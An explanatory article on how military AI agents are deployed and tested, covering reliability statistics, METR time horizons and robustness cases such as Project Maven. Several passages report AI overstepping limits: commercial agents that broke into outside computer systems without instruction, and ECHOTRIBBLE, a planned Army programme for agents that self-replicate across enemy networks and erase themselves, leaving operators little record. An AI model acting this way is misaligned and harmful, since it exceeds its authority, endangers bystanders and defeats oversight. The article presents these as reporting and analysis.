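# Reliability and evaluation of AI agents in military use

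## What military AI agents are and how armed forces test them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions and tools. Armed forces are building or already using such agents to draft documents, prepare plans, propose targets, guard computer networks and steer drones. Most of the new ones run on a large language model, the kind of trained network behind ChatGPT. The software that lets vehicles and weapons operate by themselves is an older type of agent and often contains no language model. Much of the public record comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War.

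Many officials and suppliers say these agents already work. Researchers reply that current tests cannot show how reliable the agents will be in service. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "agent", "tested" and "fielded" loosely, so clear definitions are especially important here.

### Model, agent and deployed system

An AI agent receives an objective, chooses a first step, carries it out (by searching a database or running a program, for example) and uses the result to choose the next step. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. Engineers call the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and messages in one run a trajectory.

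AI systems can be agentic to different degrees. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) look for four traits: the system runs without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing an objective without being told how to reach it, and communicates with people and other systems, sometimes by handing tasks to further copies of itself. They study command and control, which is the work of setting a military objective, directing forces towards it and adjusting as events change.

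They also distinguish the model, the agent and the deployed system, which a phrase like "the AI" conflates. The model is the trained network, which interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the control loop that repeatedly calls the model. The deployed system consists of the agents, their operators and the organisation around them.

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships, a shared map of who is where, by merging surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sonar and allied reports. It decides for itself which ship or aircraft to ask for more data, and it keeps its memory when the operators change watch. In this scenario, a radar contact and a sonar contact are actually two different vessels.

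The model may mistake two vessels for one. A developer can measure how often this happens by testing the model on a few thousand stored pairs of reports. But the agent can go wrong even with a good model. It may query only the sensors that confirm its first guess, store the merged track and base the next ten updates on it. The midnight watch then inherits a map that shows no sign of doubt and passes the track to an allied ship, where another agent counts it as independent confirmation. A test of the model alone would measure how often it confuses two vessels, but would miss the agent's failure to query other sensors and the lack of any warning to the officer on watch.

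### Four kinds of use, by what a failure does

In office work, an agent's mistakes mostly waste time, because somebody can usually catch a bad draft and redo it. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built an agent that cut the time to prepare a spot report, a short account of an event just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an article in the trade news outlet MeriTalk. Some office work has higher stakes, though. Officials coordinate responses based on spot reports, so a wrong one can do more harm than a wrong travel form.

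Agents used for planning and targeting support give advice by summarising intelligence, proposing courses of action or ranking possible targets. This advice causes harm only if a person acts on it. The agent's error rate can therefore be higher or lower than the error rate of the resulting decisions. Attentive staff will reject some bad options, but they may have no sign that the agent left out a good one.

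In cyber defence, an agent may act directly on the network, faster than anyone can review each step. It can miss an intruder, cut off a legitimate user or shut down a healthy server in the middle of an operation. Agents built for attack are a harder case. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) draws on contractor documents obtained by The Intercept to describe ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme seeking agents that enter an enemy network, copy themselves to nearby devices and then delete themselves. Experts warned that such agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to the target. Because these agents would erase themselves and communicate as little as possible with their operators, much of the record of what went wrong would presumably be lost too. It is unknown whether a working tool exists.

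When an AI agent controls a vehicle or weapon, its failures can cause physical harm that is often irreversible. In January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. *Agent Network* (2026), from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking body for defence contractors and officials, describes the demonstration as part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to field autonomous systems faster. If a drone picks the wrong vehicle, the operator may be unable to stop it because jamming has cut the link.

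### What is in service

By far the largest deployment is in office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's authorisation for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers the security of the data and hosting, not how often the models' answers are right.

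Officials have given conflicting counts of the portal's users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million of them did so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Michael's figure was probably a count of everyone who had ever logged in. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported a third figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. One week's users cannot outnumber all users to date, so either the 1.7 million figure was out of date (the department had already cited it in Fortune three weeks before, out of a workforce of 3 million) or the officials were counting different things.

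Users can also build their own agents. Google's Agent Designer was added to the portal in March 2026, and users built more than 100,000 agents within five weeks, according to a Pentagon source cited by the Potomac Officers Club. The latest figure, over half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, and is best read as a supplier's claim. Both figures count all agents created, including any no longer in use, and may include saved sets of chatbot instructions, which would not meet the definition above. An official at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said in an interview that about half of 33 apps and bots built there early in the 2026 war with Iran were still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026).

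Agent Network is much closer to combat. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, as one of seven lead projects under its January AI strategy. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names two contractors, Palantir and the smaller firm Lumbra, and states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk reported that the project will focus first on military decision-making and predictive targeting. The launch does not necessarily mean that the agents are in use. The same release refers to testing "throughout development and fielding", and in October Help Net Security still described the project as developing and testing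 agents. No public account since then appears to say which commands use the network, or with what results.

The US Army uses AI agents on its own networks under human supervision. Army Cyber Command set up a unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a few specific jobs, and by October the unit had mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, before the task force allows them onto the Army's part of the military network. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, as saying that a human remains in the loop for all of the agents' work and that the command gives an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. A separate pilot, Project Griffin, would let agents respond to attacks without waiting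 for a human operator. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for pilot work worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

### From the developer to the unit

Armed forces use "test and evaluation" as one phrase, but Richard and colleagues usefully separate the two. Testing generates data about a system under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may properly field a system with a poor test record because the alternative is worse.

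In the United States, testing has traditionally had two stages. The contractor and the government office that manages the programme are responsible for the first, developmental testing. They use it to find faults while repairs are cheap and to check the product against its specification. For the warship agent, they would replay recorded sensor data in which every vessel's true position is known and score the agent's map against those positions.

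US law has long described operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Each service has a test organisation independent of the developers, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the larger programmes. In such a test, the warship agent would go to sea with an ordinary crew, in an exercise where an opposing force jams radars and sends out decoys. The testers would watch the crew as closely as the software. An acquisition official or a commander then decides whether to buy more of the system, field it, restrict it or send it back.

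An assurance case ties a test to that decision. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that the agent keeps the map accurate enough to navigate and fight by, and the evidence is that it performed well during a week at sea. The argument must include reasons to think that week resembles the months and waters to come. For a radar set, the argument is fairly short because the radar will be the same next month. It must be longer for an agent that has since accumulated memory, gained access to new databases and met a new opponent.

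The agents now in service fit these stages loosely. Nobody could run an operational trial on each of half a million home-made agents, and a defence intelligence official told Defense One that even tracking how each one performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). At Army Cyber Command, the sandbox serves as the developmental stage, while the operational stage has merged with ordinary service. The agent works on the live network, people check its work, and the results determine what it may do next. This is a reasonable way to bring in a new colleague, but it is a test only if someone set the criteria beforehand and counted the failures. The command has not said whether anyone did.

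### What the two sides disagree about

Sceptics can question how agents are tested even when the agents perform well. Richard and colleagues drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that they rested on eight assumptions. These include that testers can define in advance what a system might do, that it behaves the same way in repeated trials, and that evidence about its parts applies to the whole. They argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions by design, so passing every required test does not justify conclusions about how a system will behave in the field. The best counterargument is that using agents provides evidence that laboratories cannot. Units already report that agents save them a lot of work. Army Cyber Command starts each agent on narrow tasks, checks it daily and gives it more freedom only if the results justify it. Commanders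 keep the decision to strike, and an enemy using the same technology will not wait for a better theory of testing. MeriTalk quoted Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, as saying, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears."

These positions are closer than they seem. The researchers concede that some of the evidence can only come from service, and they recommend staged fielding with continuous monitoring, which is roughly what Eubank describes. They also say they ran no experiments and inferred the strain on existing methods from the properties of agents, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. The remaining dispute is whether monitoring is good enough to make up for the limits of testing.

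Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, makes a more sweeping objection. He argues from complexity theory that a language model performs only a limited number of operations per token (roughly, a word fragment), so it must fail at tasks that need more computation than that. Defense One contrasted his argument with the claims made for Agent Network. The objection is weaker than it looks because an agent can use many more tokens on a hard problem or pass the calculation to ordinary software. Commanders also need to know how often an agent fails at a particular military task, which can't be worked out from his argument.

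"Does it work?" hides at least five questions, and an answer to one is often offered as an answer to another.

- How often does the agent do the task correctly, over many attempts? An agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, the leader of the team that built it said at a conference in November, as MeriTalk reported. That is a measure of speed, and the share of correct results could be high or low.
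- Under what conditions? A success rate from a sandbox or a quiet network need not hold under jamming, deception or a broken data link.
- Measured how? Pugh has put the success rate of an Army monitoring platform in detecting malicious activity at roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Without the number of false alarms, and some account of how the Army knows about the attacks it missed, nobody can say whether that is good.
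- Is it still true after fielding? Memory, new tools and model updates can all change an agent after its last test.
- Under whose control? An agent may be very capable and still exceed its orders, and in 2026 commercial agents with no instruction to attack anything broke into outside computer systems. Eubank says that none of his agents "have strayed to this point", which is reassuring to the extent that his people would have noticed.

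## Reliability as a measured rate of success

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so the reader needs to know what the tester counted as each. This applies to the roughly 90 percent rate that Brandon Pugh gave for the Army's monitoring platform.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose an agent examines drone footage of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are enemy rocket launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles.

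| | Agent flags it | Agent ignores it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicle | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real targets that the agent flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets, here 18 of 67, or 27 percent. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, here 949 of 1,000, or about 95 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise this agent as 95 percent accurate even though nearly three in four of its alerts flag vehicles that are not targets. A program that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate, because only 20 of the 1,000 judgements involve a real target.

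Precision is low here because launchers are rare. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same agent would raise 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, and its precision would be 95 percent. A trial on a range full of targets can therefore greatly overstate the agent's precision on a road full of lorries. To reach 90 percent precision on that road, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

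Whether 27 percent is good enough depends on what happens after the alert. An analyst who checks all 67 alerts does not have to check the other 933 vehicles, but misses the two launchers among them. If a weapon acts on every alert, it strikes 49 vehicles that are not launchers. The same question applies to the accuracy figures reported from Gaza.

### The same task, many times

Most agent work consists of tasks such as drafting a plan or repairing a server, rather than sorting objects, so testers count each whole task as a success or a failure. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition presupposes a clear idea of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed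 range of conditions. Language-model agents have none of these. An agent may reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and its users may ask it for almost anything. A measured success rate therefore applies only to the list of tasks tested, and a different list could give a very different number.

How failures are spread across tasks also matters. Two agents might each succeed 60 percent of the time on 100 tasks. One completes the same 60 tasks on every run and always fails the other 40, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so its users can't predict which tasks it will fail. Evaluators cannot distinguish these agents by running each task only once.

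Testers who run each task several times report pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A high pass@k is useful when a person can pick the best of several draft plans. Pass^k matters more when the agent must do a job every night unattended.

An agent can be far more likely to complete a task at least once than to complete it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives results for 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 runs of each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46 percent of single attempts and solved 85 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 12 percent. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 in a row was 18 percent. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth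 on single attempts, at 58 percent, but second on 20 in a row, at 47 percent. If each of its runs had been an independent draw with a 58 percent chance of success, 20 straight successes would happen about once in 50,000 tries. Astra's successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that it nearly always gets right, which is easier to manage than an equal chance of failure on every task.

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure such differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's service desk, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail at random, asked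 the agents how confident they were, and had a language model check the records for broken rules. They computed twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent can therefore score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, was right 16.7 percent of the time but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the others.

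Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80 percent, and overall reliability, an average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability. The gains look small partly because most agents already scored close to 1 on robustness to tool failures and changed formats, which leaves the average little room to rise. Accuracy and the composite score also use different units, so gains in one can't be compared directly with gains in the other.

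The consistency scores support the conclusion better. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion page, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 79.5 percent between those two models, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. With five runs of 26 tasks, a score of 0.829 means that the newer model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly five to seven tasks, so users could get different results from the same request.

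*New Paper*, the team's announcement of an earlier draft, reported consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent, which still circulate. The original formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five attempts. Princeton University now lists scores of 55 to 87 percent.

An unreliable agent is easier to manage if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence, and newer models are much better at this. Discrimination is the separate ability to state higher confidence on tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75 for discrimination, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. An officer who double-checked only that agent's least confident answers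 would catch hardly more mistakes than by checking answers at random.

These results come from tests on airline bookings and web research, with one control program for each set of tasks. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency don't always go together, but it gives no failure rate for any military job.

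### Errors over many steps

An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 steps without an error. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to be 99.8 percent reliable on each step. Sceptics often use this arithmetic to argue that long tasks are hopeless.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of failure and that one failure ruins the run, but real agents often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent with a 1 percent error rate per step fixed four in five of its errors, its effective error rate would be 0.2 percent, and its chance of finishing 50 steps correctly would rise to about 90 percent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR compared failed runs by older and newer agents and found that the newer ones were markedly better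 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

An agent needs some sign of an error to recover from it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents acknowledged 90 percent of the genuine error messages their tools returned in trials without planted faults. The warship agent that merges two vessels into one track receives no error message, and the resulting map looks tidy.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the agent reads its own previous output. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers reviewed failed runs by hand, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They estimate that 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on the shopping test WebShop and 48 percent on the household-task test ALFWorld resembled this pattern, though they concede that judging single steps as right or wrong is subjective.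 Richard and colleagues raise the same difficulty for command and control, where the variation testers have measured for one output behaves differently once each output becomes the next input.

Scoring whole runs is safer than relying on per-step figures, which can mislead in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one way to do this. Agents attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually six times each. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it, and fits a curve of success against that time. It uses the curve to estimate the agent's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which the agent should succeed 50 percent and 80 percent of the time. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can run unattended.

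In late February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The exact values changed in March, when METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The model could finish half of the jobs that take an expert nearly two working days, but it reached 80 percent success, a loose standard of dependability, only on jobs that take an expert about an hour. Readers who see only the 50 percent horizon therefore learn little about the model's reliability.

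The estimates are fairly stable for this type of work. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But the test no longer measures the strongest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher levels of success to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent. That is plausible, but a commander who needs 99 percent success would be relying on an extrapolation.

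The tasks are also cleaner than staff work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the problem, so someone already familiar with the work would often be faster.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to estimate from one-hour jobs how an agent will do over a week. It assumes that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The agent's success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50 percent horizon, and its 80 percent horizon should be about a third of h. But METR's 2025 paper found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was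 about fourteen. Ord now thinks that the risk declines as a task goes on. That would help on long missions, because an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Overall success is about 74 percent on ten-minute tasks, 47 percent on one-hour tasks and 44 percent on two-hour tasks. The rate drops steeply and then levels off, as if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. But the risk within each kind of task is constant, and the pattern comes only from averaging easy and hard tasks together.

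Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Much of the variation in outcomes must therefore come from differences between tasks. Zhao's analysis of METR's older data suggests that, for five leading models, the risk of failure rises during a task. With the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times, and tasks whose difficulty has little to do with their length could produce the same pattern. Until someone runs the same task at several lengths, a good record on one-hour tasks is weak evidence of reliability over a week at sea.

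### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes n trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

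Small tests are weak evidence of reliability, even when the agent never fails. By the exact formula, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. Five such runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues gave each task, are compatible with a rate of up to 45 percent.

Even 3,000 runs may be worth far less than 3,000 trials. Say a test centre has 100 scenarios and runs the agent 30 times in each. An agent that has handled a scenario once will probably handle it again, so the thirtieth run adds little. Statisticians express this as a correlation, here written r, between runs of the same scenario: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

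n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

For a correlation of 0.3, this gives 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 3,000 / 9.7, or about 309 effective runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/309, or about 1 percent, ten times the bound calculated from the raw count. More runs per scenario help little. With 300 runs per scenario, 30,000 in all, the effective number rises only to 331, and it cannot exceed 333. The test centre would do better to write more scenarios, since 970 scenarios with 30 runs each would restore the original bound of 0.1 percent. These figures are approximate. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to take it from similar tests in which the agent sometimes failed.

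Correlation of this kind is normal in agent testing. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that five attempts at the same booking task "succeed or fail together, because difficulty lives mostly in the task", and that 13 test tasks were too few to certify anything. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* used the same 24 tasks repeatedly, so it calculated margins of error by task instead of by run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) extends this principle by estimating uncertainty separately for attempts, tasks and scenarios. Runs that testers launch together can also share a server fault, so Zhao compares runs from different batches.

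Comparisons require even more runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) calculates that when the success rates of several recovery actions differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, certifying the best one would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each.

For tests of software agents, realistic scenarios with known right answers are usually much scarcer than computing time. METR estimates that about 1,000 runs take one day in theory and one to two weeks in practice, including repairs and checks for cheating. But a headquarters with 20 good exercise scenarios and the same correlation of 0.3 could rerun them indefinitely without pushing the upper bound on the failure rate below about 4.5 percent. It could still learn how much the agent's results vary from run to run, which Richard and colleagues count among the narrower claims that testing can support once the methods mature.

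### Failures too rare to test for

Some military functions need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded from calculations of this type that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. It also found that models that project future reliability from the faults found and fixed during testing still require an impossible amount of testing.

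Redundancy can make a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 1,000 times would then fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The same problem applies to agents that check each other's work, because two agents built on the same model, or on models with much the same training data, may well misread the same decoy in the same way.

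Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. They estimated that testing various safety claims would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that developers cannot show safety by test-driving alone and need other methods as well.

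Testing is still useful. Littlewood argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability, but those levels are enough for many jobs. An agent that drafts travel orders or sorts reports for an analyst may be worth using even if it fails once in 100 tries, a rate that about 300 independent trials without a failure can establish. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, while recognising that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate that way.

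*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, contains a sharper reply to Kalra and Paddock. The contributor argues that engineers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road, so the useful calculation is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose they are 90 percent sure, from the design and earlier checks, that a system practically never fails, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 1,000 trials. About 750 clean trials, a quarter of the number the rule of three requires, would then raise their confidence to 95 percent.

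The 90 percent prior confidence justifies running fewer trials only if it is well founded. For an aircraft computer, it can rest on a readable design, analysis of every part and decades of experience with similar machines. Developers cannot read a language model's reasoning from its internal workings in that way, so their prior confidence in an agent comes mostly from earlier tests, often on the same few scenarios. Counting those results both as prior knowledge and as new trials would use the same evidence twice.

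## Robustness to changed conditions and hostile input

A success rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Robustness is how well performance holds up when those conditions change or an adversary interferes. Armed forces face three threats to it. The first is natural change, when the agent meets weather, terrain or equipment unlike anything in training. The second is degraded operation, when jamming, a cut link or a broken sensor deprives the agent of data. The third is deliberate deception, when an enemy feeds the agent false information.

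In war, poor visibility, jamming and deception tend to occur together. Suppose fog blinds the surveillance aircraft's cameras, jamming cuts off the allied ship's reports, and a small boat with a radar reflector imitates a frigate. In clear weather with working links, the warship agent could compare the radar contact with the aircraft's pictures. Now it has only the radar, which the enemy has fooled. An agent might pass every separate test of fog, jamming and decoys and still fail when they are combined. Five levels of each threat make 125 combinations to test, and by the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 percent in every one would take about 37,500 trials with no failures.

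### New places, new weather

A machine-learning system learns from examples and relies on whatever features distinguished one category from another in them, including features that a person would ignore. A distribution shift is engineers' term for a difference between the training data and the data in use. Some of the clearest military cases come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort since 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, reports that models with 70 percent success rates in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

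According to figures relayed by Air Force Times in 2026, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures, the most widely repeated on Maven, date from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank on satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system alerted a rocket launcher.

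These numbers are hard to interpret because the article does not specify whether the 60 percent is recall or precision, and it gives no score for analysts in bad weather. People also see less in a snowstorm, so the gap between 30 and 84 percent probably exaggerates the machine's disadvantage in those conditions.

Maven's average score depends on how many of the images show bad weather. If one test image in ten showed bad weather and Maven scored 30 percent on those, it would need about 63 percent on the rest to average 60 percent. In a winter campaign where half of the images showed bad weather, the same program would average about 47 percent.

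Retraining can repair this kind of failure. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Maven's algorithms were not suited to snow or tanks in the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The American targeting cell gathered more satellite images and pressed its suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the cell had early technical difficulties but was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May. The repair required time, fresh images and staff who noticed the problem. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and an army may have none of the enemy's newest vehicle in the first week of a war.

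Since then, public sources have described more procedures than measurements. In 2024 a general of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that tested Maven most heavily, gave its AI system a "C", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. He said the corps tests the algorithms every 90 days and asks whether they need retooling. The figures from 2024 appear to be the most recent public ones, so they are poor evidence that Maven is either accurate or inaccurate today.

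A system may also remain confident when changed conditions make it less accurate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from 2021, describes an experimental program for recognising targets. The program first did well with data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who gave the account, blamed the training data.

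Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images because a typical recogniser scores only the categories it knows and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. It has no category for "unlike anything in training", and an unfamiliar image can still score much higher in one category than in the others. An operator who trusted only answers above 80 percent confidence would have had little protection in Simpson's example.

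The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Simpson did not say how many trials were run. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with different sensor data, not combat.

In DASH, an Air Force experiment, AI-written courses of action sometimes included the wrong sensor for the weather, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Such a plan reads well, and a reviewer needs to know the sensors to spot the error.

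### Lost links and missing data

A typical neural network always gives the same output for the same input. Once it is deployed, however, its input varies because sensors produce noise, equipment breaks and data drop out. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, reports that researchers have a poor theoretical understanding of how models behave with such corrupted data, and that the failures are often abrupt and counterintuitive.

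Missing data are especially dangerous when a system treats the absence of a signal as evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Brookings, a Washington research institute, recounts that the Royal Air Force's inquiry found several causes, including the Patriot's classification of targets, the firing rules and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identification signal. The Patriot's software was far simpler than a modern agent, but the same problem applies to both, because a missing signal can mean an enemy, a broken transmitter or a jammed frequency.

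An agent can often recover when a tool returns an error message, but jamming may leave it with old data and no error. If an allied ship's last report is 20 minutes old but isn't marked as out of date, a warship's agent may wrongly conclude from the lack of new contacts that the area is empty. Testers can check for this by freezing or delaying data feeds without telling the agent.

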